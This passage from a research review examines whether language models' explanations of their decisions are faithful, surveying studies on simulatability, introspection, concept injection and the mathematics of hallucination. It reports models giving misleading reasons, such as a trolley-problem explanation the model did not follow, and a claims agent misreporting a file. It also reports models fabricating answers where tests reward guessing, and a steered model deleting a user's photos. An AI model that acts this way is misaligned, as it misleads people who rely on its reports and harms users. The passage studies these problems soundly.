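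They tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on seven sets of yes-or-no decisions. Six sets used records from popular datasets: whether a patient has heart disease or diabetes, whether breast cancer will return, whether an employee will leave, whether a person earns over $50,000, and whether a bank's customer will respond to a marketing campaign. The seventh consisted of moral dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit. The experiment had four steps:

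1. A model decides a case and explains its decision.
2. The researchers choose a similar case from the same data. For the six sets of records, it differs in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first case and the decision, and predicts what the first model will decide in the similar case. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it.
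4. The first model decides the similar case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

Each set supplied 1,000 pairs of cases, for 7,000 in all, and the researchers averaged the results over five predictor models. They scored the explanations by what they call Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose predictors are right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 80 percent with it. They gained 10 percentage points out of a possible 30, so the NSG is about 33 percent, meaning the explanations removed a third of the errors. An improvement from 50 to 60 percent would score only 20 percent, because the possible gain was 50 points. A negative score means the explanations made the predictions worse.

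All 18 models had positive scores, from 11.0 to 36.5 percent. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The explanations were much more useful on some subjects than on others, with an average score of 42.8 percent for diabetes and 6.0 percent for the moral dilemmas.

Some explanations misled the predictors. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the next case wrong after reading it. This happened roughly 5 to 15 percent of the time. The rate was 15.1 percent for the tiny Qwen 3 0.6B, 7.7 percent for GPT-5.2 and 6.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.5.

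Researchers gave GPT-5.2 a version of the trolley problem in which a vehicle would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. The men died both times, although the principle GPT-5.2 had cited would have spared them the second time. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

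The wider results don't support the conclusion that models give respectable reasons to hide their prejudices. In the income predictions, for example, explanations were more likely to be misleading when the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly struggled to put into words how they had weighed the most relevant facts.

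Scores for self-explanation rose steadily with size across six Qwen 3 models and tended to rise in Google's Gemma 3 family, but showed no clear trend among the commercial models. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports a stronger effect of size on a different task, in which a model has to edit a text so that its own answer changes. Mayne and colleagues suggest that size matters up to a modest level of ability and much less after that. If so, insurers can't expect larger models alone to fix the problem.

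### How much the score proves

A sensible explanation from anyone might help the predictor, so a positive score doesn't show that a model has special knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had made the same decision. The models' own explanations scored higher in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. In the GPT-5 family, they scored 35.9 percent and the replacements scored 31.7 percent.

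Mayne and colleagues emphasise that the models consistently had some advantage, but the outsiders' performance is more striking. A model that knew only the case and the decision could provide about nine-tenths of the benefit. Nisbett and Wilson similarly found that outsiders' guesses resembled the students' own reports, although in that study both were wrong.

The score also depends on which cases are tested. Luo and colleagues calculated it on questions where a planted hint had changed the model's answer. It was −8 percent for one small model and −19 percent for another, meaning that a predictor did better without the explanation, although only the second result was clearly below zero. The contrast with Mayne's positive results makes sense, because an explanation will probably mention an obvious deciding factor, such as a patient's blood sugar, whereas a model swayed by something that shouldn't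 matter tends to give a more respectable reason. Dunne's case is closer to Luo's test cases, because the label that decided it contradicted the rest of her file.

Predictor models can also be poor judges of explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had them predict the output of simple text classifiers. The predictors mostly solved the classification task themselves and changed few predictions when given an explanation. Mayne and colleagues subtract the predictor's accuracy without the explanation, so solving the task directly doesn't inflate the score. But a low score could still mean that the predictor ignored a good explanation.

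Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their score is an average, so it gives little assurance about any single decision. They also tested models that had no obvious incentive to mislead, so the results may not hold for a model that has one.

### Reports that follow the wording

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, March 2026) reports a less encouraging result. Szeider holds that a faithful self-report should stay the same when the wording around the model changes but its situation does not, which he calls semantic invariance.

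Szeider gave four leading models of late 2025 an impossible task. They had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt and required something new each time. With every action, the models had to describe their current state and rate how unpleasant it was from 1 to 7. They could also use a tool described as clearing "processing strain" and returning them to a neutral state, but it only returned a message saying that the reset was complete.

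After using this tool, the models lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average. Claude Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated" (a rating of 5) to "cautiously optimistic" (a 3), though it was no closer to success. A tool that only reported the system's status had a much smaller effect. The soothing description alone produced the full drop, even when Szeider made the tool's reply neutral. When he told the models to ignore such language and report only on the task, the drop persisted in two of the four.

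This conflicts less with Mayne's findings than it first appears to, because Mayne and colleagues tested the reasons given for decisions, while Szeider tested descriptions of the model's own condition. Szeider also accepts that the ratings might accurately reflect some internal state that the soothing words had changed.

In both cases, though, the ratings are not a reliable measure of how the task is going. If Dunne's agent wrote that it had rechecked her file and now felt confident, the insurer should not count that as evidence that anything had improved.

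### Right predictions from the wrong cause

An explanation can help people predict a model's decisions and still misstate what causes them. In the addition example, someone who believed that Claude 3.5 Haiku carried the 1 would correctly predict its answer to 36 + 59, and to any other sum it gets right, even though the model uses a different method.

The same thing can happen when two factors usually occur together. Suppose the insurer's agent always follows the photo label but explains its rejections by pointing to corrosion in the plumber's report. In 90 of 100 claims, the label and the report match on whether the leak was slow. Someone who believes the explanation will predict those 90 decisions correctly. If they would have predicted 70 correctly without it, the NSG is (0.90 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or 67 percent, well above the best score that Mayne and colleagues measured. Yet the explanation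 is false, because the agent bases its decisions on the label, and the predictions fail in the ten claims where the label and the report differ. Dunne's claim is one of them. Customers with claims like hers are also the most likely to complain, so the agent could have a high average score and still give false explanations to most of the people who ask for one.

To rule this out, researchers have to test whether the explanation depends on the process it describes. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) calls this property grounding, meaning that the report would change if the internal process changed. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) presents an early method for checking whether a report and the behaviour it describes share a cause inside the model. The method is so far limited to a simple, controlled setting.

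However, knowing more about a model's internal activity doesn't necessarily make its behaviour easier to predict. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave predictor models three tools for reading another model's internal activity. None of the tools made the predictors better at judging whether a change to the prompt would change that model's behaviour. The tools usually picked up the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other.

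Karvonen and colleagues had more success by changing the prompt and running the model again. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts because it took a function's inputs, named "max" and "min", to be the limits of the result. When an AI investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 attempts. This shows what triggered the mistake, although Karvonen and colleagues say it doesn't explain the computation inside the model. Each full investigation cost one or two dollars.

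For Dunne, this kind of evidence would be enough. But a single rerun could mislead, because the same model can give different answers to an identical prompt, as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out. The insurer would also need some idea of which item in the file to change.

Luo and colleagues' method avoids the need to guess because it aims to make the decision match the explanation, instead of the other way round. A second model lists the facts in the original question and deletes every one that the first model's explanation did not credit. The first model then decides again from what is left. On the questions with planted hints, the correlation between how much each part of the question affected the answer and how often the explanations credited it rose from about 0.3 to about 0.9. Telling the models to ignore the user's opinion raised it to only 0.48 and 0.57.

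Dunne's agent attributed its decision to the plumber's report and not the photo label, so this method would delete the label and the agent would probably approve her claim. But a short explanation also leaves out facts that should count, such as the date her cover began, and the method would delete those too. When the second decision differs from the first, an insurer might do better to keep the first on hold and send the file to a claims handler with the deleted facts marked.

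## Whether models can learn to report their own workings

Luo and colleagues made a model's decision fit its explanation by deleting whatever the explanation didn't credit. A more ambitious approach is to train the model until its explanation fits the decision. To tell whether this has worked, researchers need to know what drives the decisions, and it has to be something the model couldn't guess. For example, corrosion is a common reason to reject a claim about a leak, so a model that always cited corrosion would often be right, even if it had no access to how it makes decisions.

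### Preferences that nobody could guess

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, solved this problem by giving models random preferences. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth was always shopping for a condo, for instance, and Thor for a refrigerator. Each choice involved five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and for each attribute the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100. The character chose whichever option had the higher score:

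score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅a₅

Here aᵢ is the option's value on attribute i, converted to a common scale, and wᵢ is that attribute's weight. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so common sense was no help in guessing his weights.

The researchers then trained two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character. The training data never included the weights. Afterwards the models made new choices for each character, and the researchers used these to estimate the weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, where the models could not see their earlier choices, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute.

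The correlation between the reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For versions of the models without this training, it was 0.10 and −0.01. So the trained models could report preferences that nobody had described to them.

Next, the researchers trained the models on self-report by giving them the correct weights for half the characters. On the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in one of their studies of people choosing homes.

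The training also helped with 100 new characters for whom the models had learned no special preferences. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. An insurer would care most about this result, because it wants to know about preferences its agent already has. But it is weaker evidence, because a model that uses common sense to choose a cereal for Jean Valjean can use the same common sense to guess what mattered in the choice. The training may partly have taught the models to express such guesses as numbers between −100 and 100.

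Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected, even in the fair version of the test. Training on Macbeth's choices might have separately taught a model to choose as he would and to describe his tastes. Its reports would then be faithful but not grounded, because changing how the model chose would not change what it reported.

### Whether the report and the choice share a cause

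In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (October 2026), Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau looked for grounding inside the network. They repeated the character experiment on open models from the Qwen3 family, training them on choices but never on self-report. They measured decision performance as the correlation between the weights behind a model's choices and the character's true weights, and faithfulness as the correlation between the weights behind its choices and the weights it reported.

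Between two points in training, the decision performance of the largest model, which has 32 billion weights, rose from 0.82 to 0.92. The faithfulness of its accounts rose much more, from 0.25 to 0.83. A developer who checked only the decisions might have stopped training at the earlier point, when the model chose well but described its choices poorly.

To find out what had changed, the researchers removed parts of what the model had learned, layer by layer. The model processes text through 64 layers, each working on the output of the one before. In the later version, the information about preferences was stored five or six layers earlier. The researchers suggest that the parts of the network that put things into words can use a preference only if it is available early enough.

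They tested this idea on a smaller model with 40 layers, which had learned to choose well but not to report faithfully. This time they froze the later layers, so training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20. The model still learned to choose well, and its reports became much more faithful. This is better evidence than the comparison between the two versions, because the researchers controlled where the model stored its preferences.

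Finally, the researchers asked whether they could recognise a faithful model without reading its reports. They trained 32 pairs of small add-ons to the large model. In each pair, both add-ons learned the same character from the same data, but one was built on the earlier version and gave unfaithful reports, while the other was built on the later version and gave faithful ones. For each add-on, they estimated how much every component contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were, with 1 meaning identical and 0 meaning unrelated.

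The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. In the faithful models, choosing and reporting both relied most on layer 38. In the unfaithful models, reporting also relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49. The researchers then ranked the components by their importance to one task, switched on only the top few, and tested the model on the other task. The faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover the same share of their add-ons' effect.

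This is some of the best evidence so far that a model's report can come from the process it describes, but the method is still far from a test an insurer could use. The two groups' scores overlap, so they can't settle whether any one model is faithful. Atkinson and colleagues point out that a faithful model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", right about itself for the wrong reasons. Each preference was also a sum of five numbers, which is much simpler than whatever leads an agent to reject a claim.

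Size also mattered, since only the largest of the five Qwen3 models began to report its new preferences faithfully under ordinary training. Two of the smaller ones had negative final scores, meaning their reports tended to contradict their choices, and the researchers can't explain why. A Gemma 4 model with 31 billion weights also learned to report faithfully, but without the long delay.

### Rewarding models for honest explanations

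Developers could also train explanations directly. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted either a single word or someone's opinion into a question. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say why. Adding the word "secretly" might change the answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit". A faithful explanation should mention the insertion if it changed the answer, and leave it out otherwise. Each explanation therefore earned this reward:

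reward = 1 if M = I, and 0 otherwise

I is 1 if the insertion changed the answer, and M is 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion. Mentioning every insertion would not work, because the researchers chose training cases in which only half the insertions had changed the answer.

Before training, the correlation between influence and mention was near zero in both models, each with 8 billion weights. After training, it was 0.54 and 0.40 for inserted words, and 0.66 and 0.61 for inserted opinions. The improvement carried over to question sets kept out of training, where the best score was 0.69.

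The training carried over much less well to a different kind of influence. One model trained on inserted words scored 0.18 when tested on opinions. The other model showed no transfer from words to opinions, and training on opinions did not help with inserted words. An agent trained to admit that a customer's opinion had swayed it might therefore still not mention being swayed by a wrong photo label.

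The researchers also trained models simply to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models got much better at this, but their explanations still didn't mention the insertion. Being able to detect an influence is evidently not enough to make a model disclose it. (The paper gives identical scores, to three decimal places, for this test and for the explanations on the opinion questions. That may be a reporting slip, so the exact figures need some caution.)

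Before training began, Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions changed a model's answers. They never updated this record, although training can change how a model answers. They also acknowledge that some of the improvement might come from the model's decisions shifting to match the old record.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied what happens when the record goes out of date. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change without some part of the input, such as a hint. That is the question Dunne would want answered about the photo label. The correct answers came from running the original model with and without the hint. During training, the researchers penalised the model for moving away from its original behaviour:

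total penalty = error in explanations + λ × change in behaviour

The number λ sets how strongly the second part counts. Even with this penalty, the model's behaviour changed somewhat during training, so some of the explanations it was learning were no longer accurate.

Surprisingly, the model's explanations usually followed its new behaviour. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour in 79 percent of cases for hints in multiple-choice questions, 82 percent for moral judgments of Reddit posts, and 63 percent for refusals of users' requests. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the original model better than the new one.

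A further test supports the idea that answers and explanations had become linked. When the researchers swapped internal activity between two runs, changes in the answer and changes in the explanation had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty.

The link also extended to behaviour that the model learned later. The researchers taught a model to answer nonsense questions while they trained it to explain its answers to real ones. Although it had never seen an explanation of its answers to nonsense questions, it correctly predicted how a hint affected them 90.5 percent of the time. On new nonsense questions, it was correct 79.8 percent of the time.

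These results suggest that a developer might not need to collect new explanations every time it updates a model. But Guo and colleagues trained each model on a single kind of influence, so their results don't resolve the difficulty that Cheah's models had with unfamiliar kinds. The researchers in both studies also knew which part of the input to ask about, but an insurer may not.

### Planting a concept inside the model

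The reports discussed so far were about decisions. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, asked whether a model can notice a change to its internal activity while it is answering. Lindsey recorded the activity of Claude models as they processed the request "Tell me about bread", then subtracted their average activity for other words. The result was a pattern of numbers that roughly represented bread. Adding such a pattern to a model's activity during a later conversation is called concept injection.

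Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject thoughts and asked whether it detected one. A response counted as a success only if the model answered yes, named the right concept, and reported the injection *before* mentioning the concept. Otherwise, a model that had already written about bread, for example, might have inferred the injection from its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the most effective layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one. Injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question, so Lindsey also tested injections with unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the number of yes answers didn't rise. The model detected random patterns only when they were much stronger, and even then it detected only 9 in 100.

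Some failures were odd. In one trial where the injected concept was the ocean, the model reported detecting nothing but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the choice-blindness studies, in which people defended a photograph they had not chosen. Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of the conversation and then asked whether the model had meant it. Normally the model called it an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activity, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended partly on that activity, not just on the text. Someone who can alter the activity can also make the model say it meant a word it never chose.

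Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and says many details in the models' descriptions may be invented. For example, nothing in the experiment confirms a model's report that an injected thought feels "intense".

### What the models detect

Later researchers mostly accept that some models can detect injections but disagree about what this means. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two very large open models, using 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B detected up to 54 percent of injections at the best layer, but it named the right concept in at most 14 percent of trials. Its wrong guesses were "apple" 75 percent of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models notice something unusual and then make up what it is, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers made up reasons for choosing stockings.

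Their controls also suggest that some of the yes answers may reflect a general tendency to agree. At one setting, injection led Qwen to say in 29 percent of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so a tendency to agree doesn't explain all of those reports, but it might at some other layers.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that the models may not be specifically detecting changes to their internal activity. They added a condition in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Two models that had reproduced Lindsey's result often reported an injected thought in this condition as well. The models couldn't reliably tell injection from the altered prompt even when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third possible answer. Singh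 and colleagues had to use open models because nobody outside Anthropic can alter the internal activity of the Claude models that Lindsey tested.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues) describes a harder test for three smaller open models. The researchers injected a concept at one of ten labelled words in the prompt, or at none, and the model had to say which. The text was identical every time, so it gave no clue to the answer. On average, the models found the right position in 44 to 66 percent of injected trials, while guessing among the ten would succeed in 10 percent. A general tendency to say yes could not produce this result.

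This doesn't fully answer Singh and colleagues, since a model might locate an anomaly without representing it as a change to its own thoughts. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal anomaly is introspection if the report depends on the anomaly and doesn't just translate it directly into words. Much of the remaining disagreement is about that definition. Zou and colleagues' scores are also inflated, because their tests used the 300 concepts that each model had located most accurately in earlier trials. One of the three models wrongly reported an injection in more than a third of the trials without one.

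Models may also be able to detect more than they report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that detection appears when developers train a model to prefer some answers over others. Before this training, models claimed to detect injections about as often when there were none as when there were some. But the finished models seem to have learned to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed a pattern of activity associated with refusing requests, one Gemma model's detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3 percent.

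The most negative results come from Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*. Ferrara altered the internal activity of eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers were no better than guessing. Yet in the two models where Ferrara calibrated the strength of the change, a simple program reading the same activity detected alterations with 75 and 96 percent accuracy. A model trained to report alterations did so almost perfectly, including for kinds it hadn't seen in training.

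In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), Ferrara repeated the test with a pattern of activity that distinguishes descriptions of pain from descriptions of sadness or fear. Nobody has shown that a model with this pattern feels anything. Qwen2.5-32B did not name the pattern in any of the 2,880 trials, but the pattern affected its choices. When the model had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 percent of trials under the pain pattern and 16 to 29 percent under the sadness pattern.

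Model size alone can't explain the contrast with Zou's results, since both studies included small models. The studies used different changes, concepts and questions, and success seems to depend heavily on all three. A "no" from a model is very weak evidence that nothing is wrong inside it. Ferrara's trained models also suggest that in many of these failures the information was available but the model didn't report it, which training can partly fix. Developers have also trained models to confess misconduct, but this can work only for misconduct the model can detect.

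### Whether a model knows itself better than an outsider

Privileged access is a way of knowing one's own states that outsiders don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people usually recognise without watching themselves eat. If models have privileged access, they could report things about themselves that no auditor could work out from their behaviour. Otherwise, a model's account of itself is at best another informed opinion.

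In the standard test, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first, using the same record of what the first had done. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the first model predicted itself more accurately, which suggests that it had information missing from the record. But it might have got that information by working out its answer and then describing it. Plunkett and colleagues point out that this would be a very limited kind of introspection, because a model can predict what it will answer without being able to report why.

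Song and colleagues found no such advantage in two other settings. When models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their judgments matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. In the second setting, models reported their own temperature, a number that controls how randomly the software picks tokens. A model asked to write a "factual" sentence usually reported a low temperature, whatever the real value was. Another model reading the same prompt and sentence could estimate the temperature just as well.

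Karvonen and colleagues used Binder's test to study whether models can predict if a change to the prompt would change their behaviour, a question closer to Dunne's. They trained two models, each on a record of its own behaviour and on a record of the other's. Each model got much better at predicting its own behaviour, but the other model predicted that behaviour equally well after the same training.

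Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations had a small advantage over an outside model's, even when the outside model was stronger, and even in the Gemma 3 models, which have no reasoning trace to consult. Despite the apparent conflict, this is compatible with Karvonen's result, because the outside model in Mayne's study had seen only a single decision, whereas Karvonen's had trained on many. A better-informed outside model might have eliminated the advantage.

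The character experiments can't settle the matter either, because an outsider with the same evidence does better than the model. The researchers used a standard statistical method to estimate each model's true weights from its choices, then scored the model's reports against that outside estimate, so the reports could at best have matched it.

Concept injection is the clearest evidence that models can have privileged access to their own workings, since the text is identical with or without the injection and an observer who sees only the text can't detect it. Even Singh and colleagues accept that the set-up requires privileged access, though they doubt that it shows introspection in a stronger sense. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reasonably concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal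 nor reliable.

Whether a model has privileged access to its own workings matters less to an insurer than it might seem, because an explanation can be accurate and useful to Dunne even if an outside model could have written it. Privileged access would be most valuable for an internal state that has not yet affected the agent's behaviour, because an outsider would then have no record to learn from. But an outsider can also look inside the network. In Ferrara's pain experiments, a simple program reading the models' internal activity distinguished pain from sadness with at least 98 percent accuracy, while the models themselves almost never mentioned pain.

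## Whether confident fabrication can be eliminated

A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would never make anything up, but nobody would want to use it. Critics and engineers disagree about whether a model can stop fabricating and still answer most of what people ask. *Built-In Error* and some other critiques cite mathematical proofs that it can't. The proofs hold only under assumptions that developers can often avoid by getting the model to abstain.

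### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a minimum rate of fabrication for what they call arbitrary facts, which follow no rule and so can't be worked out from other facts. A model that has learned arithmetic can add two numbers it has never seen together, but if a woman's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, the model can't work it out from other people's birthdays.

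The proof starts by estimating how much the model has missed. Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of somebody's birthday, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. By a method that goes back to Alan Turing, the chance that the next such statement concerns someone whose birthday the model has never seen is about 20 percent, the share of statements that appeared exactly once. If many facts appear only once in a sample, the sample has probably missed many more.

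Suppose the model is calibrated, which in this theorem means that statements it generates with a certain probability appear in ordinary text about that often. This is unrelated to the confidence a model states. Since about 20 percent of new birthday statements would concern people missing from the training text, a calibrated model must also generate birthdays for such people about 20 percent of the time. It can't infer the dates from that text. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of these statements will be false.

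Kalai and Vempala's simplest version of the bound holds with a probability of at least 99 percent:

fabrication rate ≥ M − C − 300F/H − 7/√n

M is the share of facts that appear exactly once, C measures how far the model is from being calibrated, F is the number of true facts of this kind, H is the number of plausible false ones, and n is the number of training documents. The paper's example is posts about who ate what for lunch, where, when and why. There are vastly more false statements of this kind than true ones, so the third term is close to zero. If half of these posts state facts that appear only once, a calibrated model will fabricate about half the time.

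For birthdays, however, the third term is 300/364, or 82 percent. That is much more than 20 percent, so the formula gives no minimum at all. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a later version that works for birthdays:

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples that are one-offs, W is the number of wrong answers to each question, N is the number of examples, and δ again measures miscalibration. With 100 million examples and a perfectly calibrated model, the result is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18, so the model would be wrong on at least 18 percent of birthday questions. This version also allows the training text to contain admissions of ignorance, so adding more of them isn't enough if the model only learns to imitate the text.

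Kalai and colleagues explain such errors by comparing generation with a simpler task, sorting true statements from false ones. Their test is an equal mix of true statements from the training text and random picks from a list of E plausible falsehoods. Any language model can be used to sort them by accepting the statements it would generate with a probability above 1/E. Each falsehood makes up 1/(2E) of the test, so wrongly accepting one adds 1/(2E) to the model's sorting error rate but at least 1/E, twice as much, to the rate at which it generates falsehoods. A similar argument covers true statements that the model wrongly rejects, provided it is calibrated. A calibrated model's error rate in generation is therefore about twice its sorting error rate, or more. This helps explain why models rarely misspell words, since spelling, unlike birthdays, has patterns they can learn.

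Both proofs depend on calibration. The first stage of training pushes a model towards it, because a model that gave some group of statements too much probability could improve its training score by giving them less. Later training doesn't necessarily preserve calibration. On a multiple-choice exam, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and clearly less so afterwards.

A model can therefore avoid fabrication by abstaining. Kalai and Vempala write that their result should not "be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to claims of inevitability, including the 2024 result by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli. A program could look up a fixed set of questions in a database, use a calculator for sums, and answer "I don't know" to everything else. It would never fabricate, and it would not be calibrated in the theorem's sense.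 OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, adds that accuracy will never reach 100 percent because some questions are impossible to answer.

There is some evidence that the theorem describes real models. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, studied how one-off facts, calibration and fabrication are related in practice. They treat the relationship as a qualitative guide because its size varied widely between models and datasets. *Innovation* (2026) also points out that in a more general form of the 2023 bound, the error term grows with the amount of training text, so with enough text the bound no longer gives a minimum rate of fabrication.

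The theorem also doesn't explain some of the best-known fabrications. Books and articles are usually listed in many places, such as web pages, CVs and reference lists, so few should appear only once in the training data. Yet chatbots became notorious for inventing them. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many titles reliably, in which case letting models consult a database would help.

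Dunne's case is also different, because her agent misreported a document in its context. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why such errors must happen, because a program can compare the output with the document and remove whatever the document doesn't support.

### Tests that reward guessing

Later training can reduce fabrication, but much of it remains. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so models score higher on average if they guess when they are unsure.

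Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, other models grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" might score 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer that contains fabrications might score 5 or 6.

They propose taking points off for wrong answers and telling the model how many. For a chosen confidence threshold t, the penalty is t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average:

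p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is more than zero, the score for abstaining, exactly when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. An answer that is 80 percent likely to be right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so it is worth giving. One that is 70 percent likely to be right loses 0.2 points, so the model should abstain. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2.)

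In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compared two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They first asked the questions without mentioning scoring, then told the models that only right answers would count and that they should guess if unsure.

| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
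|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, ordinary | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, ordinary | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

With ordinary instructions, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When both models guessed freely, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate. Its lower accuracy in the first test was therefore due to declining to answer more often, not to weaker knowledge.

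The researchers then tried a safeguard on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also the share of right answers in all four models, from 71 to 61 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49 to 36 percent for Grok 4. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. With a one-point penalty for each error, all four models scored higher with the safeguard. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.21 points per question.

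Stating the one-point penalty in the question raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22, even without the safeguard. Some of the fabrication therefore occurred because the question hadn't specified the penalty for a wrong answer, and stating it reduced fabrication without any new training. But when the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by abstaining every time.

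This is good evidence that accuracy scores penalise caution, but weaker evidence that they are why models still fabricate, because the researchers didn't train any models. Developers also set their own rewards during training, and could penalise wrong answers whatever public tests reward. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work or have worked at OpenAI, would answer that public scores influence every stage of development, including which training methods a company keeps.

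They concede that users rarely state a threshold, but an insurer could. If a wrong decision costs it nine times as much as a right automated decision saves, the threshold is 0.9. The agent should then decide only the claims on which it is more than 90 percent likely to be right, and pass the rest to a claims handler. This works only if the agent's confidence predicts whether it is right on individual claims. When Lee tested models on guessing writers' ages, most models' confidence was a poor predictor of which guesses were right.

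### What abstention costs

A model that abstains whenever it is unsure will fail to answer some questions it could have answered. Imamura (2026) shows in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* that no engineering can avoid this in some subjects.

Imamura models an AI system as any program that, given a yes-or-no question, always finishes by outputting yes, no or abstain. In the 1930s, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved results which imply that a program that always had to say yes or no would give some wrong answers in sufficiently complex subjects. A program that may abstain can avoid wrong answers altogether, so Imamura asks how many right answers it can still guarantee.

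In a formal system of arithmetic, some statements have a proof, some have a disproof, and some have neither. No program can output yes for every provable statement and no for every disprovable one, even if either output is allowed for the rest. The statements for which such a program output yes would form a set that included every provable statement and no disprovable one, and logicians have known since the 1950s that no program can compute such a set.

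A program could search through all possible proofs until it found a proof or a disproof, but the search would never end for a statement that has neither. To guarantee that it always finishes, the program needs a rule for when to stop and abstain, and any such rule will miss some long proofs.

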